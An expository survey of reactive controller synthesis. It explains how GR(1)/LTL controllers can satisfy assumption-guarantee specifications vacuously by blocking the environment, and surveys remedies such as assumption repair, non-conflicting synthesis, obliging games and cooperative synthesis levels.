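In the maze, suppose the only assumption is that the obstacle visits the lower left cell infinitely often, without the clause about the robot being in its way. This formula passes the test, because an obstacle that never leaves the lower left cell satisfies it against any robot. The robot can still complete its task with the waiting strategy described above. Now suppose the obstacle moves into the upper row while the robot is close enough to take the lower left cell first. This obstacle depends on the robot to let it return, so its strategy is not in the set, and the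 definition requires nothing of the controller against it. A robot therefore meets the definition if it patrols properly until the obstacle makes such a move and then occupies the lower left cell forever, even though this violates the assumption.

Aminof and colleagues prove a result that explains this. If the formula is a valid assumption, every controller that satisfies the implication also achieves the goal under their definition. Any protection the definition gives therefore comes from rejecting formulas that are not valid assumptions, rather than from rejecting controllers that the implication accepts.

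The definition even accepts some controllers that the implication rejects. Suppose the robot stops patrolling once the obstacle makes a risky move, but stays out of the obstacle's way. The obstacle keeps returning to the lower left cell, so the assumption holds on the run, and the implication requires the robot to finish its trips. The strategy-set definition does not require this, because the obstacle could not have guaranteed its return against every possible robot. Aminof and colleagues consider the implication too pessimistic in such cases, since it guards against an environment that behaves as if it knew the controller's strategy. In the maze, though, the implication seems closer to what a designer would want, because the obstacle did what the specification assumed and the robot had no reason to stop patrolling.

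They also show that if some controller achieves the goal under their definition, then some controller satisfies the implication. Standard synthesis for the implication can therefore solve their problem, but it can also return the same blocking controllers as before. The proposal is more useful as a test of assumptions than as a new criterion for controllers, though it is a weaker test than assumption compatibility. It checks only whether the environment can guarantee the formula from the start. Assumption compatibility requires this from every state, so it would reject the maze assumption because of the states in which the obstacle has moved away.

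### Assumptions computed by algorithm

If engineers often write faulty assumptions, an algorithm might write better ones. Chatterjee and colleagues start from an unrealizable specification and compute an assumption that makes it realizable. They require that the environment can guarantee the assumption without constraining the controller's outputs, the test Aminof and colleagues later used. They also want the assumption to restrict the environment as little as possible.

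Their cancel and grant example, in which a grant may not directly follow a cancel signal or another grant, shows why this is difficult. Chatterjee and colleagues compare several candidates that are weaker than forbidding cancel altogether, including these three:

- Always (request → eventually not cancel).
- Always (request → next eventually not cancel).
- Always (request → next eventually (not cancel or grant)).

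The first assumption is too weak if the controller sets its output before it reads the input in each round. The client sends a request with cancel off, which already satisfies the assumption for that request. If the controller does not grant in the next round, the client turns cancel on forever and blocks the grant. If the controller does grant, the client sends a second request in that same round, again with cancel off, and then turns cancel on forever. The controller cannot grant the second request in the following round, because it may not grant twice in a row, and the cancel signals block any later grant.

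The second candidate avoids this by requiring cancel to be off in some round after the request. Infinitely many assumptions lie between the two in strength. The third is weaker than the second, because it lets the client keep cancel on once a request has been granted, but it is still sufficient.

The third candidate mentions grant, which the controller sets, but the controller cannot falsify the assumption because the client can always satisfy it by turning cancel off. A grant only removes the need to do so. The repaired request and grant assumption also mentions the controller's behaviour without letting the controller falsify it. Mentioning the controller's output in an assumption is a problem only when that output can make it impossible for the environment to satisfy the assumption.

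The algorithm works on the game graph in two steps. It first removes a minimal set of the environment's moves, which gives a safety assumption. It then creates a liveness assumption by selecting some of the environment's remaining moves and requiring the environment to take them infinitely often if it has the opportunity infinitely often. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that the environment can meet the combined assumption. Finding the smallest set of moves for the second step is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm is known. For simple liveness goals, the algorithm finds in polynomial time a set from which it cannot drop any move.

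The 2008 method's result can be hard to read. In *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications*, Alur, Moarref and Topcu object that the method produces an automaton that may have no equivalent LTL formula. Their method produces short GR(1) formulas. It starts with a counter-strategy, a strategy by which the environment defeats every controller, and derives candidate assumptions that would rule it out. It adds a candidate, checks whether the specification is now realizable, and repeats if it is not.

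Alur and colleagues try the method on a request and grant example with an extra signal, *clear*, which plays a role similar to *cancel*. At first the environment defeats the controller by keeping *request* and *clear* on forever. The algorithm generates the assumption that *request* is off infinitely often, but the environment can still win by keeping *clear* on. Further steps produce several assumptions that make the specification realizable. Two of them imply that *clear* never occurs. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that this may not match the designer's intent and leave the choice to the user.

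Their formal requirements do not exclude assumption-violating controllers either. A new assumption must make the specification realizable, and some run must satisfy all the assumptions together. The assumption "eventually *out*" can meet both conditions even though the controller can falsify it. The second condition shows only that the environment and the controller could fulfil the assumptions together, not that the environment could do so alone.

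Later work made such repairs faster. In *Symbolic Repairs for GR(1) Specifications*, Maoz, Ringert and Shalom present two algorithms that infer new assumptions. One can produce many different repairs but may miss some cases. The other produces only one repair, but always finds one if it exists. Because both algorithms work only from the specification, an engineer must still check whether a new assumption is true of the real environment.

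### Removing assumptions and making them permissive

Sometimes the best repair is to delete an assumption. *Which of My Assumptions are Unnecessary for Realizability* (2023) describes a method that reduces a specification's assumptions to a core, a set that is still enough for realizability but that the tool cannot reduce further. In the paper's evaluation, unnecessary assumptions were "highly prevalent" in benchmarks from the literature, and automatically removing them reduced the total synthesis time in almost all cases. The resulting controllers also met their guarantees in more environments.

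The original request and grant specification needs no assumptions, because a controller that grants in every round answers every request whatever the client does, so its core is empty. With both assumptions deleted, a controller that never grants fails as soon as a request arrives. Deleting them closes this loophole more simply than the repair with w, although an engineer might want to keep them as a record of how clients behave.

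Deletion helps less in the maze. Either of the original assumptions is enough by itself, so a core would contain only one of them. If the remaining assumption concerns the lower left cell, the robot can no longer win by trapping the obstacle there, because an obstacle in that cell satisfies the assumption. But the robot can still take the cell when the obstacle leaves, so an assumption that is necessary for realizability can still be exploited.

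In *Permissive Assumptions in Logical Controller Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Nayak (2026) sets out three requirements for computed assumptions. They should be sufficient, so that the controller can win if the environment meets them, and implementable, so that the controller cannot win by falsifying them. They should also be permissive, allowing every run on which the controller's specification holds, including runs that depend on the environment's cooperation. "Never cancel" is sufficient and implementable but not permissive, because it forbids runs on which a client sometimes cancels and still gets all its grants. Permissiveness gives a definite standard, whereas Chatterjee and colleagues found that a unique weakest assumption need not exist.

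Nayak expresses these assumptions as constraints on the environment's moves in the game graph:

- The environment must never take an unsafe move.
- It may take a co-live move only finitely often.
- If it has the chance to take moves from a live group infinitely often, it must take at least one of them infinitely often.
- A conditional live group imposes this last duty only on runs that visit a given set of states infinitely often.

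The algorithm finds the states from which the controller and the environment could satisfy the specification together. It marks as unsafe every environment move that leaves this region. It then marks the moves that the environment must eventually stop taking, and groups the moves that lead towards states the run has to keep visiting. The computation takes polynomial time in the size of the game graph, even for a class of goals that includes everything LTL can express. But translating an LTL formula into such a graph can require a lot of computation.

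Permissiveness matters most when engineers design several components together. If the assumptions about another component are too narrow, they may exclude the only behaviour that lets both components meet their specifications. Nayak's method therefore computes what each component needs from the others, adds this to the others' specifications, and repeats until the specifications are compatible. Each component's controller then has to make the assumptions about that component true.

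A person who shares a workspace with a robot has no such specification. For this case, Nayak uses the computed assumptions while the robot is running. The robot adapts to the person's actions where it can, and asks for cooperation only when it cannot make progress otherwise.

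## The view that the controller must leave the environment able to comply

An engineer can also keep the assumptions and require more of the controller, as Majumdar and colleagues do with the maze. They read an assumption as describing a mechanism in the environment that will make the assumption true, possibly by reacting to the controller, as long as the controller does not prevent it. On this reading, there is nothing wrong with assuming that the obstacle keeps visiting its two cells. The obstacle is another robot with its own tasks, which it will carry out if it can get through, so the fault lies with the controlled robot for blocking its way.

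A controller must therefore meet two requirements. It must satisfy A → G, as before, and it must be non-conflicting. This means that after every finite history that can occur under the controller, the environment still has some continuation on which all the assumptions hold. Let L be the set of infinite runs that the controller allows, and L_A the set of those runs on which A holds. The second requirement is then

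pfx(L) = pfx(L_A)

where pfx stands for the set of all finite prefixes of the runs. Every run in L_A is also in L, so the right side never contains a prefix that the left side lacks. The equation fails exactly when some history can occur under the controller but can no longer lead to a run that satisfies A.

This requirement concerns only liveness assumptions. The game graph already encodes the safety assumptions, because it has no moves that break them. A client that repeats a request too early makes a move that is not in the graph, so the controller is not responsible for what follows.

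The controllers described so far fare as one would hope:

- The maze strategy from slugs fails. Once the robot has settled in the lower left cell, no continuation brings the obstacle back there.
- The intended maze strategy passes. While the robot waits in the lower middle cell, the obstacle cannot return to the lower left, but it can go on to the upper right, and the robot then clears the way. Temporary obstruction is allowed.
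- The controller that never grants fails. So does the contrived one that answers every request but withholds the later grant that the client needs.
- C3, the anomalous controller that is best-effort but not assumption-preserving, fails too, so the new requirement is stricter than best effort.

If a specification is well-separated, the environment can satisfy the assumptions from any point, whatever the controller does, so every controller for it is non-conflicting. Requiring the controller to be non-conflicting therefore makes a difference only for specifications that are not well-separated, which the advocates of repair would rewrite.

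### Why no LTL formula can express the requirement

Majumdar and colleagues use a pair of game graphs to show that it is impossible to write the new requirement as one more guarantee and run an existing tool. In both graphs, q5 is the only state that satisfies the assumption.

The first graph allows a run that goes from q0 to q1 and then cycles through q2, q3 and q4 forever. The environment can still reach q5 from every state, so a controller that produces this graph is non-conflicting. The second graph allows only the cycling run. A controller that produces it is conflicting because the environment can never reach q5.

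An LTL formula accepts a controller if the formula is true on each of the controller's runs. The first graph allows the cycling run, so any formula that accepts that graph must be true on that run. The cycling run is the second graph's only run, so no formula can accept the first graph and reject the second.

The argument extends beyond LTL to every condition that each run satisfies or violates on its own, including all ω-regular conditions, which are those that finite automata reading infinite sequences can recognize. Non-conflictingness is a property of the whole tree of possible behaviours, since it depends on which branches remain open at each point.

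This requirement can be expressed in CTL*, which extends LTL with the quantifiers "on all continuations" and "on some continuation". For one assumption, the requirement is that at every point of every run, some continuation reaches a state that satisfies the assumption. Requiring one such visit is enough, because the requirement still holds after each visit and the environment can therefore visit such states infinitely often. With several assumptions, the environment can visit their states in turn.

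### Origins in supervisory control

Control engineers had met the same problem long before. Supervisory control theory, which Ramadge and Wonham founded, studies systems that produce sequences of discrete events, such as a factory in which machines start, finish and break down. The uncontrolled system is called the plant. A supervisor watches the events and can disable some of them, such as the start of a machine, but not others, such as a breakdown. Based on the events so far, it specifies which events may happen next, and the plant determines which of them occurs.

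The original theory covered processes that terminate, and it required the supervised plant to be non-blocking, meaning that the plant can still complete its task after any history. Around 1990, Thistle and Wonham extended the theory to processes that run forever. Their counterpart to non-blocking is the non-conflicting requirement, under which every finite sequence of events that the plant and supervisor can produce together must extend to an infinite sequence that satisfies the plant's liveness assumptions.

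Majumdar and Schmuck (2020), in *Supervisory Controller Synthesis for Non-terminating Processes is an Obliging Game*, compare supervisory control and synthesis directly. They write that translating a supervisory control problem into a synthesis game with the goal A → G gives the wrong answer, though it looks natural, because it allows controllers that satisfy the implication vacuously. Such a controller was never a solution in supervisory control. Researchers in the two fields noticed their common ground early but then largely lost touch, which may partly explain why synthesis tools lacked the requirement.

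The older theory had no ready-made tool either. Thistle published an algorithm for general ω-regular conditions in 1995, but its operations on automata are so intricate that, as far as Majumdar and Schmuck know, nobody has implemented it. Most later work in that field on non-terminating processes considers plants without liveness properties of their own, so the supervisor has no liveness assumption to violate and ordinary synthesis suffices.

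### Obliging games

Chatterjee, Horn and Löding (2010) developed a closely related idea in the theory of games in *Obliging Games*. Their motivating example is a Streett condition, a fairness condition with several pairs of requests and grants. For every pair, if requests recur infinitely often, grants must too. A controller could win by preventing the environment from making any requests, but a better one would let the environment make as many as it likes and still be fair.

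An obliging game therefore has two conditions. The controller must satisfy the strong condition on every run, and after every history it must leave open some continuation that satisfies the weak condition. Hausmann and Piterman (2024), in *Faster and Smaller Solutions of Obliging Games*, call a strategy "graciously winning" if it does both.

How obliging games relate to non-conflicting synthesis depends on the choice of the strong condition. If G is the strong condition and A the weak one, the controller must meet its guarantees even if the environment breaks the assumptions. No robot could do this in the maze, because the obstacle may stop in the middle column. Majumdar and colleagues seem to have had this choice in mind when they wrote that obliging games are harder to win because winning does not depend on the assumptions. If the strong condition is instead A → G, and A is still the weak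 one, graciously winning means exactly what the 2019 paper requires. Hausmann and Piterman, one of whom co-wrote that paper, treat environmentally friendly GR(1) synthesis as a special case of obliging games.

*Obliging Games* shows how to convert an obliging game into an ordinary one on a larger graph. The added states record information about open branches that no formula over the original runs can express. Majumdar and Schmuck use this conversion for supervisory control. They write that the formal reduction was "almost trivial" once they had seen the connection between the two problems. The reduction extends non-conflicting synthesis from GR(1) to all ω-regular conditions.

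### An algorithm that restricts waiting

For GR(1), Majumdar and colleagues change the solver instead of using the larger graph. They adapted a computation from supervisory control and proved that it works for GR(1) games. A simplified version of the computation already existed, but without a proof. They report learning shortly before final submission that Ehlers, Könighofer and Bloem had independently solved the same problem for robot missions in 2015.

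The standard solver's term for waiting does not check whether waiting in a state could ever lead to the goal. The new algorithm adds this check through an operation called the conditional predecessor. For two sets of states P and P′, CondPre(P, P′) contains a state in these cases:

- If it is the controller's turn, at least one available move leads into P.
- If it is the environment's turn, at least one available move leads into P, and every available move leads into P or P′.

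On the environment's turn, the controller can thus be sure of staying in P or P′, but it can get into P only if the environment makes that move.

The new formula uses this operation in its last term and adds a fourth nested computation, over a set W:

νZ. μY. νX. μW. (F_G ∩ Pre(Z)) ∪ Pre(Y) ∪ ((Q ∖ F_A) ∩ CondPre(W, X ∖ F_A))

The μ means that W starts empty and grows. The first states to enter are goal states and states from which the controller can force progress. A waiting state enters only if some move leads from it to a state already in W. Every waiting state in W therefore has a path to the goal or to a state closer to it, although the environment may have to choose some of the moves along that path. States from which the controller can only keep the run away from F_A never enter W.

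The other two terms still use the ordinary Pre, which counts a state as good for the controller if the environment has no legal move there. So the formula alone does not remove the kind of blocking that jtlv produced. It also needs a game graph in which the environment can always move.

Each winning state now gets a rank (i, j), where i is the round in which the state entered Y and j is the round in which it entered W. The solver compares ranks by i and uses j to break ties. On its own turn, the controller moves to a state with a lower rank, unless it is at a goal state. The environment can raise j by choosing an unhelpful move while the controller waits. But whenever the run visits an assumption state that is not a goal, the controller can force i to fall. If the environment keeps its assumption, i can fall only finitely many times before the run reaches the goal.

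### What changes on the small game graph

On the graph with states q0 to q9, the standard solver gave q2 and q8 the same rank, although only q2 leads to the goal state q4. The new computation gives them different ranks.

In the first round of Y, W begins with q4, which gets rank (1, 1). State q2 joins next, with rank (1, 2), because the environment can move from there to q4 and its only other move, to q3, stays in the waiting region. Then q1 and q3 join with rank (1, 3), since both lead to q2. No other state outside F_A can join at this point.

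The second round adds q0, an assumption state from which the controller can force the run into the states already found, and then q6. The third adds q5 and q7. The new algorithm never adds q8 or q9, because no path leads from them to the goal. The standard solver counts both as winning, so the new algorithm finds fewer winning states.

The ranks now determine a sensible strategy, in which the controller moves from q1 to q2 and from q6 to q0. It therefore does not win by keeping the assumption false. At q2 the environment may still move to q3, which raises the rank from (1, 2) to (1, 3), and it may do so again after the run returns to q2. To satisfy its assumption, the environment must eventually stop moving to q3 and move to q4 instead.

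If a game started in q8, the algorithm would report that no acceptable controller exists, whereas a standard tool would return one that blocks the environment from meeting its assumptions. Designers may sometimes want something in between, such as a controller that interferes with the environment as little as its guarantees allow. Majumdar and colleagues mention finding a "minimally violating" strategy as future work.

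### A side condition

The fourth computation keeps a path to the controller's goals open, whereas the definition of non-conflictingness requires a path to the environment's goals. The first condition can hold without the second when the controller can meet all its guarantees while blocking the environment from its goals, like the coach who injures a player and still wins the match. Such a controller could cycle through goal states forever without leaving a path to F_A.

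The theorem therefore requires that every run that meets the guarantees also meets the assumptions. This condition is sufficient but not necessary for the strategy that the algorithm extracts to be non-conflicting.

The engineer can test automatically whether the guarantees imply each assumption. For each one, the test removes from the game graph all states that satisfy it, then checks whether the remaining graph contains a run that meets the guarantees. If it does, the guarantees do not imply that assumption. The maze fails this test. The robot can travel back and forth between its goals while the obstacle stays in the lower left cell, so its guarantees do not imply that the obstacle ever visits the upper right.

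Majumdar and colleagues solve this by adding each assumption that fails the test to the guarantees. In the maze, the robot's goals then include the obstacle's goals. This does not make the implication harder to satisfy, because the robot must meet its guarantees only on runs where A holds, and the added goals hold on those runs too. In symbols, A → (G and A) is true on exactly the same runs as A → G. The addition does change the search for a strategy, because the solver must now keep the obstacle's goals reachable as well as the robot's own.

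### Computational cost

When there are several assumptions and guarantees, the controller works toward the guarantees in a fixed cycle, as in standard GR(1) synthesis. It also keeps track of which assumption it is waiting for. The synthesis algorithm takes on the order of m·n·N² symbolic steps for m assumptions, n guarantees and N states, the same bound as the standard algorithm.

The fourth nested computation does not increase this bound. By a known result on nested computations of this kind, the number of steps with d alternating levels grows as a power of N, where the exponent is d/2 rounded up. The exponent is therefore 2 for both three and four levels.

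The equality holds only for symbolic algorithms, which manipulate whole sets of states at once. If an algorithm handles states one by one, the bound also includes a factor for the number of transitions in the graph, which Majumdar and colleagues note makes it worse than the bound for the classical approach. They conjecture that other algorithms could close the gap. A shared upper bound is also a poor guide to actual running times, which they measured separately.

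### The maze benchmark

Majumdar and colleagues built their algorithm into slugs and compared it with the standard one on five versions of the maze. Three versions have three columns and between 2 and 20 rows, with one goal per row for the robot and one for the obstacle. The other two have two rows and either 25 or 63 columns, with two goals each. In all five, a passage one cell wide connects the rows.

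They also ran both algorithms on a control version of each maze, where the obstacle can move up to two steps per round and jump over the robot. According to the paper, this prevents the robot from falsifying the assumptions.

| Maze (columns × rows) | Goals per player | Standard, falsifiable | New, falsifiable | Standard, control | New, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 2 | 10 states, under 1 s | 46 states, under 1 s | 35 states, under 1 s | 50 states, under 1 s |
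| 3 × 10 | 10 | 34 states, under 1 s | 1,401 states, 8 s | 1,119 states, 1 s | 1,513 states, 13 s |
| 3 × 20 | 20 | 64 states, 21 s | 5,799 states, 201 s | 3,926 states, 37 s | 6,000 states, 163 s |
| 25 × 2 | 2 | 94 states, under 1 s | 2,144 states, 4 s | 744 states, under 1 s | 2,318 states, 4 s |
| 63 × 2 | 2 | 397 states, under 1 s | 14,259 states, 32 s | 4,938 states, 2 s | 15,465 states, 54 s |

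In all five falsifiable mazes, the standard algorithm returned a controller that blocks the obstacle. These controllers are far smaller than the new algorithm's. With 20 goals per player, the blocking controller has 64 states and took 21 seconds to compute, while the non-conflicting one has 5,799 states and took 201 seconds.

In the control version of the same maze, where blocking was impossible, the standard algorithm's controller had 3,926 states instead of 64. Most of the difference in size therefore arises because the blocking controller never visits the 20 goals and so does not have to remember which comes next. The new algorithm's controllers are still about 1.4 to 3.1 times as large as the standard ones in the control mazes, because they also track the assumption they are waiting for.

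The new algorithm was also slower in the control mazes, where its protection was unnecessary. With 20 goals, it took 163 seconds, compared with 37 for the standard algorithm. An engineer could reasonably check first whether the specification is well-separated and use the standard algorithm if it is.

Majumdar and colleagues also tried a heuristic that pairs each guarantee with a single assumption and lets the controller wait only for that assumption while it pursues that guarantee. Any controller the heuristic finds is correct, but it can miss controllers that exist. It found controllers in the three-column mazes but not in the two wide ones, where the controller has to switch between assumptions on the way to a goal. It was not always faster than the full algorithm. In the falsifiable maze with 10 goals per player, the heuristic took 3 seconds and the full algorithm took 8, but with 20 goals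 the heuristic took 337 seconds and the full algorithm took 201.

The benchmark shows that the standard algorithm can choose blocking consistently across a family of problems, and that the new one finds a proper solution to the same problems in minutes. It doesn't show how common blocking is in practice, because all five mazes follow one template in which everything has to pass through a single gap one cell wide, which makes blocking unusually easy. The paper's only other tests use three specifications distributed with slugs, none of which has liveness assumptions. On the realizable ones, both algorithms returned the same strategy in almost the same time, as expected with no liveness assumption to falsify. The paper doesn't measure how much computation the new algorithm would need on an industrial specification with many liveness assumptions.

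### Environments that cannot use the open route

The requirement guarantees that some continuation satisfies the assumptions, but the real environment may be unable to follow that continuation. Majumdar and colleagues describe the requirement as implicitly assuming that the environment is "maximally flexible", and they give an example in the maze.

The robot is waiting in the lower middle cell and will move once the obstacle, now in the upper row, reaches the upper right cell. Suppose the obstacle has a battery and must return to the lower left to recharge before it can go to the upper right. The robot is blocking the only way back, so neither completes its task. The game graph doesn't include the battery, so in the graph the obstacle can go to the upper right at any time and the robot's strategy counts as non-conflicting.

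An engineer who knew about the battery could add its charge to the states of the game graph. An obstacle with too little charge would then have no move to the upper right, and a robot that cut it off from the lower left would be conflicting, so the algorithm would have to find another strategy. But the result would again depend on how accurately the engineer had modelled the environment, a dependence that the extra requirement was supposed to reduce.

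A variant of the request and grant example, constructed here for illustration, shows how weak the definition is. Suppose the client also controls a signal s, unrelated to requests, and the controller issues a grant only in rounds where s has been on for the previous thousand rounds. After any history, the client can turn s on, leave it on, and from then on receive a grant in time for every request, so the controller is non-conflicting. It also satisfies A → G, since the original assumptions entail the guarantee. Yet a client that has no reason to touch s will wait forever. The ranking makes the 2019 algorithm unlikely to produce such a controller, but the requirement permits it, because a compliant continuation only has to exist, even if the environment is unlikely to find it.

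### Faster methods for richer conditions

The 2019 algorithm handles only GR(1), and its inventors left general LTL to later work. The conversion from *Obliging Games* already covered richer conditions, but it requires the controller to store the state of an automaton that tracks the weak condition. A small automaton is enough for GR(1) assumptions, which only require that certain states recur. For a Streett condition with k pairs of requests and grants, the automaton can have about k·2ᵏ states.

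Hausmann and Piterman remove this exponential growth by letting the players commit to long stretches of behaviour instead of single moves. The controller proposes a certificate, which is a complete future run that satisfies both the strong and the weak condition. A certificate has a finite description, since a finite path followed by an endlessly repeated loop always suffices. If the environment accepts the certificate, the controller wins. The environment can also follow the certificate for a while and then depart from it at one of its own moves, after which the controller must propose a new one. If the environment departs infinitely often, only the strong condition decides who wins.

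This game implements the idea of leaving a way open literally, because the controller must always be able to name one. The controller needs to remember only the current certificate and its position in it, so its memory grows linearly with the size of the weak condition. The paper compares the bounds for a weak Streett condition with k pairs and a strong condition that is the negation of a Streett condition with d pairs. The older method needs up to d·k·2ᵏ⁺¹ memory values, and the new one needs up to (4d + 2k)·N for a graph with N states. For d = 2, k = 20 and N = 1,000, this is about 84 million values for the older method and 48,000 for the new one. For some simpler weak conditions, the older bound is slightly better.

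The number of possible certificates is exponential, so a solver cannot list them all. Hausmann and Piterman instead test whether a suitable certificate exists, which often takes little computation. In many cases this also lowers the worst-case bound on running time exponentially. They note that the specialized algorithms for GR(1) have slightly better complexity than the general conversion.

In an ordinary synthesis game, if no controller can win, the environment has a single counter-strategy that defeats all of them. Obliging games do not guarantee such a counter-strategy when they are played with ordinary strategies. But Hausmann and Piterman prove that one side always has a winning strategy if the controller must announce whole future runs and the environment can respond to them.

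### When only some assumptions hold

A non-conflicting controller must let the environment comply, but it need not do anything more if the environment does not comply. *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (Krishna, Mallik and Suman, 2026) illustrates this with a game of matching pennies. In each round the controller shows heads or tails, and the environment, having seen this, shows a side of its own coin or skips the round. The environment is assumed to show each side infinitely often, and the controller must achieve infinitely many matches on each.

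Nothing the controller does can stop the environment from showing either side, so every controller is non-conflicting. To win against every environment, the controller must eventually settle into showing heads until the environment does, then tails until the environment does, and so on. If the environment stops showing heads but keeps showing tails regularly, the controller ends up showing heads forever and never gets another match, although switching to tails would have given it infinitely many. The implication is still satisfied because the assumption about heads has failed.

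Bloem and colleagues called this laziness. One could try to rule it out while also requiring non-conflictingness, but according to Krishna and colleagues, the straightforward way to do both takes time doubly exponential in the number of assumptions and guarantees. They instead compute a library of non-conflicting strategies in advance, one for each subset of the assumptions (1,024 strategies for ten assumptions). Each strategy achieves as many guarantees as possible when only its subset holds.

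While the system runs, a monitor for each assumption estimates how likely that assumption is to keep holding. No finite observation can determine whether a liveness property holds, so the monitor outputs a number between 0 and 1 instead of a verdict. At each step the controller picks a strategy from the library at random, with probabilities based on these estimates. Krishna and colleagues prove that the choice eventually settles on the right strategy with probability 1. Their prototype took a few hundred steps to do this on every benchmark, and it finished on problems where the straightforward combination ran out of time.

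The proof requires two conditions. The time between successive occurrences of whatever an assumption requires must be bounded, and the environment must fulfil the same assumptions whichever non-conflicting strategy the controller uses. The obstacle with the battery violates the second condition. It can complete its rounds if the robot stays out of the middle column, but not if the robot waits there, even though both behaviours are non-conflicting in the model without a battery.

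The earlier paper *Robustness-by-Construction Synthesis* (2022) also builds controllers that adapt to the environment at run time, working directly from obliging games. It defines a family of such games and proves that a strongly adaptive controller exists exactly when each game in the family has what the paper calls a uniformly gracious strategy. Finite-memory strategies for the separate games can then be combined into a single controller.

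## The view that the controller should cooperate as far as it can

The algorithm of Majumdar and colleagues returns only non-conflicting controllers, so it returns none if every controller that satisfies A → G at some point leaves the environment no way to comply. In *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis*, Bloem and colleagues instead sort controllers into levels of cooperation and want synthesis to return one from the highest level that the specification allows. If the environment's behaviour later makes a higher level possible, the controller should move up to it.

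At the top level, the controller ensures that both the assumptions A and the guarantees G hold, whatever the environment does. It often cannot do this, but it may still be able to satisfy A → G while leaving the environment free to satisfy A. In worse cases, it cannot ensure even A → G, but it should at least keep it possible for both A and G to hold with the environment's help.

### Three strengths of demand

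Let φ be any property of runs, such as A, G or A → G. An engineer can demand φ of a controller in three strengths:

- **On every run:** every run that the controller allows satisfies φ.
- **Always reachable:** after every finite history that can occur under the controller, some continuation gives a run that satisfies φ.
- **Reachable at the start:** the controller allows at least one run that satisfies φ.

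Ordinary synthesis uses only the first. The second, applied to A, is the idea behind non-conflictingness. Bloem and colleagues leave the third out of their main hierarchy because it is so weak. A controller could satisfy it by offering a single good run and behave arbitrarily once the environment departed from that run.

In all three cases, φ concerns the whole run, including the part that has already happened. For example, if a client has repeated a request too early, the assumption about polite clients has permanently failed, and A is no longer reachable.

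### From 128 combinations to 15

Bloem and colleagues apply the first two strengths to four properties: A, G, A → G, and "A and G". This gives eight demands, but "A and G on every run" only combines two of the others, so they drop it. Seven basic demands remain:

- on every run: A, G, or A → G;
- always reachable: A, G, A → G, or "A and G".

The last of these is not redundant. Suppose A requires an input signal to eventually stay off forever, and G requires the same signal to come on infinitely often. The environment can bring about either one after any history, so each is always reachable, but no run satisfies both.

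Any selection from the seven demands is a possible level, which gives 2⁷ = 128 combinations. Many of them are equivalent, because some demands follow from others. One reduction rule is that if A → G holds on every run and A is always reachable, then "A and G" is always reachable. Since A is always reachable, any finite history can be continued into a run on which A holds. G also holds on that run, because A → G holds on every run.

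Under this rule, if a selection contains "A → G on every run" and "A always reachable", adding the reachability of G, of A → G, or of "A and G" changes nothing. The eight combinations of these three optional demands are therefore equivalent. The other rules are simpler. Whatever holds on every run is also always reachable, G implies A → G, and A together with A → G implies G.

After all the reductions, 15 levels remain. One is the empty selection, which has no requirements, so every controller satisfies it. Of the other 14, six include the standard requirement that A → G holds on every run. The remaining eight are for specifications or situations in which no controller can ensure A → G. For the earlier specification that needs the environment to switch i on after o, standard synthesis produces no controller, but a controller that keeps o on makes G always reachable.

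The number of levels depends on which demands the hierarchy includes. Adding "A or G" in both strengths gives 23 levels, and also adding the demands for reachability at the start gives 77.

### The computer-repair contract

Bloem and colleagues illustrate the six correct levels with a contract between an IT provider and a customer. The provider promises that whenever the customer's computer breaks, one of two things will eventually happen. Either the customer gets a new computer, or the old one works again and free printing supplies arrive with the repair. This promise is the guarantee G. There are three assumptions:

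- The road to the customer is clear infinitely often.
- If the road is clear while a technician is working on the computer, the computer will eventually work.
- If the provider deliberately blocks the road, it is not clear.

The third assumption is not written into the contract, but it is true of roads, and it lets the provider satisfy the contract by making A fail. If the provider blocks the road forever, the first and third assumptions cannot both hold.

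The paper compares five behaviors that the provider could keep up forever. All of them satisfy A → G, so standard synthesis could return any of them.

| Level | Provider's behaviour |
|---|---|
| A and G on every run | none possible |
| G on every run, A always reachable | 5. Delivers new computers and leaves the road open |
| G on every run | 4. Delivers new computers but blocks the road |
| A → G on every run, A always reachable | 3. Keeps a technician at work, brings supplies and leaves the road open |
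| A → G on every run, G always reachable | 2. Blocks the road but delivers supplies |
| A → G on every run | 1. Blocks the road and does nothing else |

Behaviour 1 is the clearest example of an assumption-violating controller. Once the computer has broken, the provider will neither replace it nor bring supplies, so G can no longer hold. Behaviour 2 is slightly better because, although the provider still makes A fail, supplies keep arriving (the model lets them past the roadblock). G would then hold if the broken computer started working by itself, which occasionally happens.

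With behaviour 3, the provider relies on the assumptions as the contract intends. The road may stay blocked for other reasons, and then the computer may never work again. But if the assumptions hold, the technician succeeds and the supplies are there. Behaviour 4 achieves G without help, although the roadblock still makes A impossible.

Behaviour 5 achieves G and leaves A reachable. It also ensures two of the three assumptions, because the provider sends no technician and never blocks the road. The remaining assumption concerns the rest of the traffic, which the provider does not control, so the provider cannot reach the top level.

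The controllers from earlier sections fit on the same scale. In the request and grant specification, the controller that never grants is at the lowest of the six levels. The contrived controller that answers every request but withholds the later grant is at the same level as behaviour 4. A controller that grants in the round after each request is at the same level as behaviour 5. It answers every request and prevents the client from breaking the rule against repeated requests, but it cannot make the client send requests infinitely often.

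The level of behaviour 3 corresponds to the non-conflicting requirement, and Majumdar and colleagues note that their approach coincides with only one level of the hierarchy. This match depends on excluding the environment's illegal moves from the game, as they do. *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* includes the safety assumptions in A. If the environment can break one of these assumptions at any time, it can prevent A from being satisfied whatever the controller does, and then no controller attains that level.

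### Building a maximally cooperative controller

The possible behaviours of a controller form a tree. Each node stands for a finite history of inputs and is labelled with the controller's output at that point, and each infinite branch is a run. Whether a property is always reachable depends on the whole tree, so Bloem and colleagues use tree automata, which accept or reject entire trees.

They start with ordinary automata that read a single run and check A, G, A → G, or "A and G". They then turn each demand of the chosen level into a tree automaton:

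- For "φ on every run", a copy of the automaton for φ follows every branch, and every copy must accept.
- For "φ always reachable", the tree automaton picks one input at each node as the recommended way forward. A branch that follows the recommendations from some point on must satisfy φ, while a branch that keeps departing from them is exempt. Starting from any node, the environment can therefore reach φ by following the recommendations.

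The product of these automata runs them side by side and accepts exactly the trees that meet all the demands. The level is realizable if the product accepts any tree. A standard test checks whether it does and, if so, also produces a controller. Testing every level this way finds the highest one that a controller can ensure from the start.

A higher level may become available later. Suppose a robot can meet its guarantees only by asking an operator once to go through a start-up sequence, and A requires the operator to make no mistakes in it. At the start, A may not stay reachable, because a single mistake would make it unreachable. Once the operator has completed the sequence correctly, the robot can avoid asking again, so A stays reachable.

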